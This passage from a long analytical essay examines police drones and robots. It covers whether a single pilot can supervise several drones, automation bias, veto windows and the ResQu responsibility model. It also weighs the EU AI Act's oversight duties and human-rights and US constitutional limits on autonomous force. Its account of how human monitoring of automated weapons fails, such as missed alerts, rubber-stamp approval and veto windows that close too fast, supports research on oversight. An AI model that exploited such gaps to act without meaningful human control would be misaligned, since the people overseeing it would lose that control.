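Manufacturers' promises, such as Boston Dynamics' ban on arming its robots, offer limited protection. Marijan points out that a competitor, Ghost Robotics, lets customers mount guns on its robots. According to the ACLU of San Diego, Ghost has built a robot with a rifle for the military market. The ACLU compares armed robots to a "forbidden fruit" that will remain tempting until the law forbids them. A police department that wants an armed robot can buy from another company, or do what Dallas did and attach a bomb to a machine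 whose maker never intended it as a weapon.

No machine chose to use force in these cases or in Dallas, but there could be cases that outsiders have not heard of. The Marshall Project (2022) notes that police and prosecutors have been secretive about sophisticated electronic equipment that began in the military, and few places have a law like California's. A department would struggle to hide a robot that had shot someone in public, but it could own or test an armed one for some time before outsiders knew.

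### Why automation has stopped short of force

The staffing shortage explains much of the difference. Las Vegas makes about 2,000 drone flights a month. If each one occupied a pilot for 15 minutes, that would come to 500 hours, and software that took over a third of the flying would save about 167 of them. If the drones were armed and pilots spent two minutes considering force on each of ten flights a month, letting software make those decisions would save only 20 minutes. The shortage pushed police to automate flight, but it would put almost no pressure on them to automate decisions about force, because those decisions would be rare.

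Speed could still be a reason for autonomy, as it is when a gunman is already shooting. But that argument applies only to a few extreme emergencies, not to something that happens two thousand times a month. Police have to make it publicly, and nobody can treat autonomy in those cases as a minor improvement to a routine job.

The two kinds of decision also involve different people. A police department that wants to fly more drones applies to aviation specialists, who mainly assess the risk of collision. A department that wants an armed robot may face elected officials and protesters, at least where a law like AB 481 requires a hearing. San Francisco's supervisors changed their minds about armed robots within a week. The number of drones per pilot seems unlikely to draw similar protests, even though it may affect far more people.

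Automated flight could still lead to autonomous force if one programme combined it with armed drones. At present, the police departments with four drones per pilot use them to watch people, and the company selling armed drones to schools uses a human pilot for each attack. If police put Tasers on a remotely controlled fleet, a pilot could have to decide whether to fire one while three other drones were in the air. Skydio's software can already follow a suspect a pilot has selected. An armed drone could then reach the suspect, keep him in view and fire on command, but the pilot might be too busy to give the command quickly.

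The staffing argument would then apply to force. Police could say they needed either more pilots or permission to let drones fire by themselves, which would require only a software change. This makes remote weapons a more important step towards autonomous force than automated flight is. A department that flies unarmed drones without pilots would still have to buy weapons, win permission to use them and defend that choice in public, while one that had armed drones and too few pilots could present autonomous force as a small change.

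## Whether a supervisor still controls the machine

A pilot who supervises four police drones can probably still control where they fly. She has much less control over decisions about people, because she can study only one scene at a time and learns about the others mainly from alerts. Her control is weakest when a scene turns tense and her judgement matters most.

### From flying to watching

Someone who steers a single drone has to watch its video, so she knows what led up to the current scene. Suppose she supervises four: one over the man behind the shops, one at a car crash, one at a barricaded house and one over a school where an alarm has gone off. While she talks to officers at the crash, the man may drop his hammer or a friend may join him. When she switches back, she can see where he is but not what happened in between. Unless she keeps checking every screen, she depends on software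 to alert her when something changes.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divided the time an operator spends on each robot into four parts: checking which robot needs her, recalling what it was doing, working out what it should do next and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part of the total when one person ran several robots. Software that flies a police drone mostly takes over that part. The pilot still has to do the other three parts, and for more scenes.

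### How many machines one person can run

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can run effectively the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as a measure of how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues developed the idea for teams of robots in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). The usual formula combines neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, with interaction time, which is how long a person needs to put it right.

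$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose a drone over a quiet car park can safely go 120 seconds without attention, and the pilot then needs 30 seconds to check it. The fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or five, because she can check four other drones while she leaves the first alone.

Then the man with the hammer starts arguing with a shopkeeper. Now she can look away for only 30 seconds and needs 60 seconds to follow what is happening. The fan-out falls to 30 ÷ 60 + 1, or 1.5, which in practice means one drone. The FAA's usual limit of about four drones per pilot would suit the quiet car park but would be too high for the argument, and the situation can change within seconds during a single flight.

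The formula also treats all the drones as alike, but a real fleet would be mixed. A drone at a quiet scene takes up 30 of every 150 seconds, or a fifth of the pilot's time. A drone at a tense scene takes up 60 of every 90, or two-thirds. One tense scene and three quiet ones would therefore need 127 per cent of the pilot's time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the pilot could supervise three quiet scenes or one tense one, but not a tense scene and a quiet one together.

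Neglect time is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured how long a simulated robot could run before it reached its goal or got stuck, but these times were much longer than the neglect times they saw when people used the robots. Video of the sessions showed that people redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, and that they set short, easy goals because they did not trust it with longer ones.

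For police, the bigger danger is measuring how long a pilot can neglect the drone instead of how long she can neglect the people it is watching. A drone may be able to hover safely for 20 minutes, but a man below it can pull a knife in a second. A manufacturer's record of safe flights is evidence only about how long the pilot can neglect the drone.

### Problems nobody has noticed

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for the time a machine spends waiting for its supervisor:

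$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

If each drone waits 30 seconds for attention, the fan-out drops from five to three in the quiet car park and from 1.5 to 1.3 during the argument. A drone may wait because the pilot is busy with another one, which the queue calculation for overlapping calls covers. It may also wait because she has not realised that anything is wrong.

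Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones followed planned routes to their targets, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person used one of four versions of the software. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

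Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Participants forgot drones that were circling near a target, or did not try to redirect drones that were flying into danger. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 per cent for the version with the veto, which did best, and by up to 67 per cent for the other versions.

Extra help from the computer sometimes made things worse. When one version warned people about busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

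Only three people used each version, so the experiment cannot rank the versions reliably. It also measured delays, not whether anyone vetoed the right shots. But it suggests that a department that counts only the time its pilots are busy will overestimate how many drones they can supervise.

### What the alerts miss

Better alerts are the obvious remedy for unnoticed problems. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes work with six US police agencies to build a tool that would provide them. Five officers first described how they work with video, and four said that following several feeds at once was overwhelming. One detective could bring up four videos together but "can't fully make sense of each one".

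The officers also helped choose 38 kinds of event that police would want to know about, from arson to someone propping a door open. The researchers then sent a robot on ten campus routes, by day and by night, while 22 actors staged incidents. The tool used a large AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to review the video in short segments and flag anything on the list, with a reason and a confidence level for each flag.

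The system found 66 per cent of the segments that contained an incident, but only 47 per cent of its flags were correct. Without the researchers' additions, the same AI model found only 36 per cent of those segments, but 70 per cent of its flags were correct. The researchers deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer emergencies.

That choice is reasonable for reviewing recordings, but it would make the tool difficult to use on patrol. The published rates imply that the tool wrongly flagged about a third of the segments where nothing notable happened. Each robot produced a new segment every 25 seconds, so ten robots on a quiet patrol would raise roughly eight false alarms a minute. A newer AI model might do much better, but incidents are far rarer on real patrols than on staged ones, so even a good detector could produce mostly false alarms.

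Nine police professionals then tried the tool on three tasks, including finding a fight on a bridge and looking for a suspect from a description. They liked it, and six said they could dismiss many false alarms by glancing at the attached picture. One detective said, "Even when it's wrong, it saves time". They also noticed that it tended to miss incidents that were small, brief, badly lit or at the edge of the picture.

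Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a tool can let one operator supervise several robots effectively, but their test does not establish this. The professionals reviewed recorded video, so they could rewatch it. A live supervisor who gets no alert has no reason to look at that screen, and the incident may be over by the time she does.

### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert, or to do nothing because no alert came.

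The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A police system would therefore encourage a pilot to approve a launch if approving took one click but refusing required her to type a reason.

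Professionals may be more careful than the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task. The academy teaches its students about AI, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the teaching made the difference. The study was also a survey, so wrong answers harmed no one.

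*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result and an incentive to finish quickly.

Comparable experiments on police are hard to find, but there is evidence about what police want from AI tools. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve criminal investigators in the United Kingdom. The investigators wanted to check both the data that went into a tool and its results. One preferred a slower tool if it was more accurate, and another wanted the tool to indicate when its results were uncertain. These are healthy attitudes, but investigators usually have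 time to check. A pilot watching four live scenes may share them and still approve whatever appears on her screen because she has less time.

More accurate software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is plausible, because someone who has seen 500 correct alerts has little reason to check the next one carefully.

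Distrusting the machine can be just as dangerous as trusting it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. A supervisor therefore has to know when to disagree with the machine, which is harder than being generally suspicious.

### Time to say no

A veto window is a short period in which a person can stop an action before the machine carries it out. This puts her on the loop, meaning the machine doesn't need her approval, so the action goes ahead if she is distracted.

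The length of the window matters most when the pilot is busy. Suppose the tense scene occupies her for 60 of every 90 seconds and she does not break off. If a seven-second window opens on another drone at a random moment, there is a 59 per cent chance that it closes before she is free. With a 30-second window, the chance is one in three. A loud alarm might get her attention sooner, but she would then have to stop watching the argument.

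For *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) recruited 274 people online to watch video from a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. Some participants could choose from six actions. For others, an AI system had blocked the unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one.

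People with one option left were faster and more accurate than the rest, because the AI never blocked the correct action. They rejected the remaining option only about 3 per cent of the time. This does not prove automation bias, because accepting was correct in nine of the ten emergencies and rejecting gave them no alternative. But after the last emergency, in which every action led to a crash, they felt less responsible than people with more options, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, but were no more accurate.

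A pilot who can only approve or veto a Taser shot is in much the same position as the people with one option. Her choice would be more meaningful if the screen also let her keep the drone back and talk to the man, but she would need time to consider it. Seven seconds might be enough to choose how to land a damaged drone, but it is very little time to decide whether a man holding a hammer is about to use it.

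### How much the human decides

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much of an outcome the person determines. Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Call the machine's recommendation *Y* and the final action *Z*. Then

$$\text{human share} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

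The human share is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the recommendation is known, divided by the uncertainty beforehand. The share is zero if the recommendation always predicts the action, and 100 per cent if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the action at all.

Suppose software recommends launching a drone for half of all calls, and the pilot overrules 5 per cent of its recommendations, whether they are to launch or not. Before anyone knows the recommendation, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Afterwards it is

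$$-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29\text{ bits}$$

The pilot's share is therefore 29 per cent. If she overrules only 1 per cent of the recommendations, it falls to 8 per cent. If she always agrees, it is zero, because anyone who knows the software's recommendation can predict her decision, even if she approves every launch.

The share measures how much influence a pilot has, not how carefully or how well she uses it. A pilot who studies every call and agrees 99 per cent of the time gets the same 8 per cent as one who barely looks and occasionally refuses a call by accident. A pilot who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. A department would therefore need other evidence to find out whether its pilots use their influence sensibly.

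Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies targets and needs some human involvement before it attacks. They assumed an ideal operator, who knows exactly how good the machine is and makes the best use of its advice. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, her share fell below 20 per cent. When their abilities were equal, it was between 40 and 60 per cent if both were accurate, and between 60 and 80 per cent if neither was. Her share fell because relying on a better machine was rational, so training her to be less biased would not restore it.

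The operator's share rose again when her values differed greatly from those built into the machine. Even with a machine three times as good as she was, her share reached 40 to 50 per cent if she needed much stronger or much weaker evidence before attacking. A police pilot who thinks wrongly using a Taser is far worse than the software's settings imply would overrule it more often, and she would be right to do so if her values were better.

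Police pilots may have less influence than the model predicts, because it assumes that the person and the machine have independent information, such as a view of the target and a radar signal. A drone pilot usually watches the same video that the software has just analysed, so a shadow that makes a phone look like a gun may fool them both.

The model gives the same score to a human in the loop and a human on the loop because it leaves out time. When time is short, the two are not equivalent, since a veto window can close before the pilot has decided anything. But the result is still a useful warning that requiring someone to press a button does not by itself give her much control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons made the same point, saying that an operator who is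 "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little if any judgement.

### How to keep the supervisor in control

Supporters of multi-drone flight accept some of this. Charlton writes that departments need clear rules for when not to fly several drones, and that the approach fails if extra drones add work faster than the software removes it. She wants trained staff, helped by alerts, to supervise the drones in "defined, manageable scenarios". One such scenario is two drones covering the same incident, because the pilot has only one set of events to follow.

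Charlton also recommends simulation training, so that pilots can practise with several drones before they do it on real calls. Practice should help, but it has limits. Participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment still lost track of their drones after training for 90 to 120 minutes and passing a test, though police pilots would have much more experience.

Simulation might be even more useful as a test. A department could plant known errors among the alerts and count how many each pilot caught, with one drone and then with four. If a pilot caught nine in ten with one drone but only five in ten with four, the department would know how much the extra drones had weakened her supervision. The test would also distinguish a careful pilot who agrees with the alerts 99 per cent of the time from one who barely looks at them.

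Another safeguard would be an automatic return to one-to-one control. When a scene turned tense, the system would leave the pilot with that drone and send the others home or pass them to a colleague. This fits the fan-out calculation, which allows her only one drone in those conditions. It would also leave fewer drones available when calls overlap, so a department that relied on it would need spare pilots. Software that had to recognise tense scenes would miss some. A simpler rule would switch to one-to-one control for any chase and any call that mentions a weapon, and let the pilot trigger the switch herself at other times.

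### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise or set a minimum time for a veto.

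These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems the Act lists by use, including several police tools, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

For police, the list includes face recognition at a distance and software that assesses the reliability of evidence. It also includes AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches police to them, so software that launched drones automatically in response to such calls would probably count as high-risk. Software that only steers a drone around buildings is not on the list. This part of the Act could therefore give a pilot a legal right to effective controls over the launch but not over the flight.

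Article 14 is stricter about face recognition at a distance, requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement as disproportionate, so the extra check may not apply where a mistake could lead to an arrest.

Faas and colleagues argue that a "pseudo-choice", in which the person has no real alternative, should not count as effective oversight under the Act. If regulators agree, a European police force could not comply just by giving an overloaded pilot a veto button. The force would have to show that the pilot had the time and information to use it.

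## Whether autonomous force can meet human rights standards

No human rights treaty bans autonomous police weapons by name. But police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and there seems to be no public evidence that a machine can reliably judge either. Some opponents would object even to a machine that made no mistakes, because they think only a person should decide to kill someone.

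### When police may use force

The basic rule comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most countries, including the United States, and forbids governments to take life "arbitrarily". *General comment No. 36* (2019), from the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the treaty, explains that a killing can be arbitrary even if national law authorises it. Police may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. They may not use it to stop someone from escaping unless that person is a serious and imminent danger to others.

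The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) give officers more detailed rules. As far as possible, they must try non-violent means first. If they have to use force, they must keep it proportionate to the offence and their aim, limit injury and get medical help quickly. They may intentionally kill with a firearm only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life", and they must normally identify themselves and give a warning first. The principles are not a treaty, but the Committee expects police operations to comply with them.

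These rules amount to three tests. Force is necessary if police cannot achieve a lawful purpose by milder means. It is proportionate if the harm it causes is not excessive for the threat. Precaution requires police to plan operations so that they are less likely to need force.

The European Court of Human Rights applied the test of precaution in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers had shot dead three unarmed members of the IRA in Gibraltar after officials told them the suspects could set off a bomb by remote control. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but still found that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because officials had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. If a robot shot someone, a court that followed this reasoning would examine the choices of the people who programmed and deployed the robot.

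The law of war is more permissive than human rights law. Soldiers may generally kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, and the proportionality rule protects nearby civilians but not the fighter. Police must also consider the suspect's life and judge him as an individual. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* contrasts this duty with the scope for "categorical killing" in war.

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, thought autonomous weapons were even more worrying in policing than in war. In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, Heyns (2016) argued that police have a duty to protect the public and that their decisions about force require more personal involvement than a soldier's. He accepted that software could help a person who kept meaningful human control, which means that she understands, decides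 on and answers for each use of force. The law should then expect more of her, he thought. Without that control, he wanted the weapons to have no role in policing.

The Human Rights Committee takes a slightly different position. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it recommends that nobody develop and use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. Such a weapon could therefore be acceptable, but a government that wants one would have to prove that its use meets this condition.

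These rules also apply to a police robot armed with a Taser instead of a gun. The Committee wants independent tests of less-lethal weapons, and it would let police use them only when milder measures have failed or clearly would fail. Heyns warned the UN General Assembly that officers might rely on the "less lethal" label and not ask whether the force was excessive, according to Common Dreams (2014). The Committee also says only properly trained officers may use these weapons. It is hard to see how a department could comply if software decides when to fire, since a trained officer would not be making the decision.

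### A man with a knife

Suppose a man holding a knife stands 6 metres from an armed autonomous robot and 20 metres from the nearest person, a woman at a bus stop. An officer in the robot's place would have good reason to be afraid. American police trainers often cite a 1983 exercise by Dennis Tueller, an instructor in Salt Lake City, in which an attacker covered 21 feet (6.4 metres) in about 1.5 seconds. At that pace, the man could reach the robot almost at once but would need nearly five seconds to reach the woman.

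The first question is whether any person is in danger. The Basic Principles allow an officer to shoot in self-defence, but self-defence cannot cover a robot, so killing the man to save it would fail the test of necessity. Danger to the robot could matter indirectly, for example if the man might take its gun or if it is the only thing between him and the woman. Even then, the justification would be the danger to other people, which would have to be real and imminent.

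| What the man does | Time to reach the woman | Could lethal force be lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still and shouts | He is not approaching her | No |
| Attacks the robot | He is not approaching her | No, because only equipment is in danger |
| Walks towards her | About 14 seconds | Not yet, because there is time to try something else |
| Runs at her with the knife raised | Under 5 seconds | Possibly, if nothing milder would stop him |
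| Drops the knife and raises his hands | He has stopped | No |

A robot can measure the man's distance and speed accurately, but these measurements do not show what he intends. If he is walking towards the woman, he may mean to attack her, or he may be carrying a newly bought kitchen knife to the bus. He may also be threatening to hurt only himself. An officer would look at his face, listen to what he was saying and notice whether the woman seemed to know him.

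Next, someone has to consider the alternatives, such as having the robot warn the man, tell the woman to leave or drive between them. But a warning works only if he can hear it, understand it and think of a safe way to respond. A deaf man or someone in a mental health crisis might keep walking. Human Rights Watch adds that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, which could mistake their fear for a threat.

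If the man does run at the woman, the force still has to be proportionate. A gun would be excessive if a Taser would reliably stop him. But a Taser could make him fall on the knife, and either weapon could hit someone behind him.

The judgement must also keep up with events, because a machine's correct decision to fire could be wrong a second later. A man advancing with a knife may stop halfway and drop it, which removes the reason to shoot. But surrender is not always clear. He might hold on to the knife while raising his hands, or kneel in a way that looks like reaching for something.

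Finally, an investigator would ask why the police had sent an armed robot there alone. If it could have watched from 30 metres away while officers cleared the bus stop, its position may have created the emergency. Even perfect software could not correct that mistake, because the department decided how to deploy the robot. The duty to get medical help also requires somebody to be near enough to provide it.

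### Reading people

In *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), Human Rights Watch accepts that a machine can take account of something as obvious as a weapon. It doubts that a machine could understand tone of voice, facial expressions and body language, because officers partly read these by relating to the suspect as a fellow human. It also argues that nobody could program a robot in advance for every situation.

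This last objection was stronger in 2014 than it is now, because modern AI learns from examples and can respond to situations nobody wrote a rule for. In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch replies that training data limits these systems too, and that software sold to detect weapons in video may still misread the context. It also still sees "little prospect" of a machine defusing a standoff as a person could. That prediction looks less certain now that Hangzhou's traffic robots can answer questions in ordinary speech, although giving directions is much easier than persuading someone to put down a knife.

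In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro (2016) makes a similar argument about intention. He says engineers can already build a robot that aims and fires a gun or Taser with some accuracy, but that it is far harder to build one that fires only when the law allows, because officers must judge whether a person can do harm and whether he intends to. They infer both partly from social expectations. The man at the bus stop can do harm because he has a knife, but officers must judge his intention from details that might mean something quite different in a restaurant kitchen. Asaro also worries that a robot might misread some people, including children, people with mental illness and those who use canes or prosthetic limbs.

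He also raises the problem of deciding which rules to program. In his view, American policies on force fall short of international standards, so a robot that followed most of them perfectly would be "dangerous and downright scary". He does not think it would be enough for a robot to do as well as American police do now.

Supporters can reply that officers misjudge people too, sometimes because they fear for their own lives. Human Rights Watch admits that police violate rights, "sometimes egregiously". Examples of machines making mistakes therefore cannot settle the argument without evidence of whether machines make more mistakes than people, or worse ones. Autonomous robots would also have to do better than remote operators, who are also out of danger.

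Researchers could test directly whether autonomous force can meet human rights standards by filming actors in several thousand encounters and having an independent panel decide when, if ever, force became lawful in each. Officers in a simulator, remote operators and the software would then respond to the same scenes. The researchers would count how often each used unnecessary force, failed to protect someone or missed a surrender, and check whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups than others.

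The standard would have to be very high because lethal force is rarely justified. Suppose armed robots attend 10,000 calls about people with weapons, and lethal force is necessary in 50 of them. A program that is right 99 per cent of the time, both when force is necessary and when it is not, would correctly shoot about 50 people and wrongly shoot about 100. To limit wrongful shootings to about one, it would need an error rate of 1 in 10,000 when force is unnecessary. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, researchers would have to test the program in about 30,000 scenes where force is unnecessary without a wrongful shot, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested.

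No such comparison seems to have been published. The Human Rights Committee puts the burden of proof on governments, so the lack of one is a reason not to use the weapons, even for someone who thinks software will eventually outperform officers.

### Dignity

Heyns also objected to autonomous killing regardless of how accurate the machine is. He told the UN in 2013 that a human being has to decide to use lethal force and so take responsibility for each life lost. Human Rights Watch likewise argues that respect for dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made as well as on the result. It says a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means, and reduces people to measurements such as weight, heat and sound, which the group calls "digital dehumanization".

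Suppose the man runs at the woman and only a bullet will stop him. An officer or an autonomous robot could fire the same shot at the same moment, and it would be necessary and proportionate either way. According to the dignity argument, the robot's shot would still wrong him, because nobody would have considered his life before ending it.

Critics of this argument question what difference that makes to the suspect, who dies either way and gains nothing from an officer's anguish. Many killings by humans also involve little thought about the value of a life, as when an officer panics and fires within a second. If an officer hates the suspect, the killing may be less respectful than one by a machine.

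Human Rights Watch could answer that even a panicking officer can hold back, and it cites research on soldiers' reluctance to kill. But that is partly a claim about results. If compassion makes officers kill fewer people, the test with actors should show the difference. If it does not, the argument has to rest only on how the decision to use force is made.

The engineers who write an autonomous robot's software and the police chief who sends it are deciding about a type of person, before they have met the individual the robot will confront. A legislature also decides in advance when it lets officers shoot in certain circumstances, but an officer then has to apply the rule to the individual.

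The hardest objection to the dignity argument is that following it could lead to more deaths. If autonomous robots wrongly killed eight people a year in a country where officers would have killed ten, banning the robots to protect dignity would mean two more wrongful deaths a year. That would be very hard to justify to the victims' families. Still, people often care about how a decision is made as well as how accurate it is. Few would let software send defendants to prison without a judge, even if it convicted slightly fewer innocent people.

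Dignity is a respectable reason to oppose autonomous killing, but its strength depends on how many lives would be lost by rejecting it. Nobody has yet shown that autonomous robots would save any lives, so rejecting them may lose none. The same objection applies to a supervisor who approves whatever the machine proposes, because she has not really considered the targeted person's life either.

### The American test

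American courts judge police use of force under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Memphis officer who killed Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect, as the boy climbed a fence to escape. The officer was reasonably sure that Garner was unarmed. The court held that police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others.

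*Graham v. Connor* (1989) made reasonableness the test for all force police use in arrests and stops. Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Police handcuffed him, and he ended up with a broken foot. The Supreme Court said judges should assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight, and allow for the need to make split-second decisions.

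The US constitutional test is looser than the international one. Under *Garner*, for example, police may sometimes shoot an escaping suspect because he has committed a violent crime, whereas the Human Rights Committee requires a serious and imminent threat.

In *Policing Police Robots*, Elizabeth Joh asks how robots might change what counts as reasonable force. *Garner* allows deadly force when a suspect poses a serious threat to "the officer or others." If no officer is at risk, only a threat to others could justify deadly force, so the constitutional test would become stricter for robots without any change in its wording.

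Courts should also make less allowance for split-second decisions. A remote operator might still have to make one if the man ran at the woman. But the people who set an autonomous robot's rules would have had months to think about them, so it is hard to see why a court should excuse their mistakes as the result of haste.

Courts could instead take a less demanding approach and ask only whether a reasonable officer might have fired in the robot's place. The software would then benefit from an allowance that judges made for frightened people. The Supreme Court has not ruled on autonomous force, so it is unclear which approach it would choose. Legislators could settle much of the question by stating that danger to a machine never justifies force against a person.

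The Supreme Court's decision in *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) suggests that police could not easily avoid constitutional responsibility by blaming the machine. Police had put a lorry across a road, and a man fleeing in a stolen car crashed into it and died. The court treated the roadblock as a seizure because police had intended it to stop him. If police programmed a robot to stop people, its use of force would probably count as a seizure too, even though no officer fired.

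In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court said that judges must consider everything relevant that led up to a shooting, not just the moment of danger. This brings American law closer to the test of precaution, since a judge could consider why police had put the robot so near the man. But the court did not decide how far officers are to blame for a danger they created.

### Protests

Crowds are harder to judge than a single person. Human Rights Watch points out that peaceful protesters may wear helmets or gas masks, carry mock weapons or push one another. A peaceful march also remains peaceful if opponents attack it, so police, or a machine, would have to distinguish the people who started a fight from those defending themselves.

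The Human Rights Committee was more definite in its 2020 guidance on protests than in its guidance on the right to life. It said police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if these could apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. The ban does not clearly extend to a drone that releases pepper spray autonomously. In 2016, Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, had proposed a broader rule requiring officers to remain "personally in control" of any release of force.

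The broader rule fits the products on sale better, because they were designed for controlling crowds rather than for rare emergencies with a gunman. Asaro notes that police in Lucknow, India, had obtained five drones for spraying pepper at crowds, and that a South African company was marketing a drone with tear-gas pellets to mining companies for use against strikers. The Human Rights Committee says police should not use less-lethal weapons on crowds if less harmful means would work, so even a human operator controlling the drone would need a good reason to spray.

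Autonomous weapons could also remove a check on abusive governments. In 2014, Human Rights Watch argued that even hardened troops may eventually refuse to fire on their own people, while machines would not. This is a serious worry in a dictatorship. It matters less when a democratic city is deciding whether to buy a robot for standoffs, though a later government could inherit the robot.

### Surveillance

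Even an unarmed police drone can discourage people from protesting. Someone who thinks the police are recording every face may stay home, and the recordings could also identify her friends. Surveillance drones have filmed and profiled protesters in France and Hong Kong, according to Human Rights Watch. It would make little difference to a potential protester whether a pilot or software was flying the drone, but automation lets the same number of pilots watch far more streets.

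The group claims more broadly that developing autonomous weapons would probably require mass surveillance, because AI needs so much data for training. This may be too pessimistic, since researchers can use actors, as Zhou and colleagues did when they tested their alert system for patrol robots. But staged scenes may not prepare a machine for real crowds, so a company would be tempted to collect footage of the public. Under human rights law, the company would need to show that collecting this footage was necessary and proportionate.

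A police robot trained only on staged footage would still record people while it patrolled. Switching off face recognition and deleting footage unconnected with a crime would each reduce the intrusion. Neither change would make the robot much worse at checking whether a man still has a hammer.

### One officer's bias and one program's

Software can treat people differently because its designers gave it too few examples of some groups, or because the examples reflect past discrimination. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20 per cent in one system and above 34 per cent in the other two. The study shows that a product can work very well for one group and badly for another. However, it is now old, and guessing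 gender is a different task from judging a threat, so its figures do not predict how a police robot would perform.

In an interview with GBH (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits warned of "a tool for supercharging police bias". He thought it obvious that a system prone to bias should not be able to kill people. A biased program could affect more people than one prejudiced officer, because it would act the same way wherever police installed it.

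A small bias can cause many mistakes when many robots share it. Suppose an officer has 500 encounters a year, half of them with members of a minority, and bias makes her wrongly see a threat in one extra person out of every thousand minority members she encounters. She would make one extra mistake every four years. If 1,000 robots each had the same number of encounters and the same bias, they would make 250 extra mistakes a year.

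A thousand officers with that bias would make just as many errors, so replacing them with robots would not necessarily make matters worse. But some officers are fairer than others, colleagues may step in, and a resident who meets a hostile officer one day may meet a decent one the next. If every robot runs the same program, that resident could face the same error every time.

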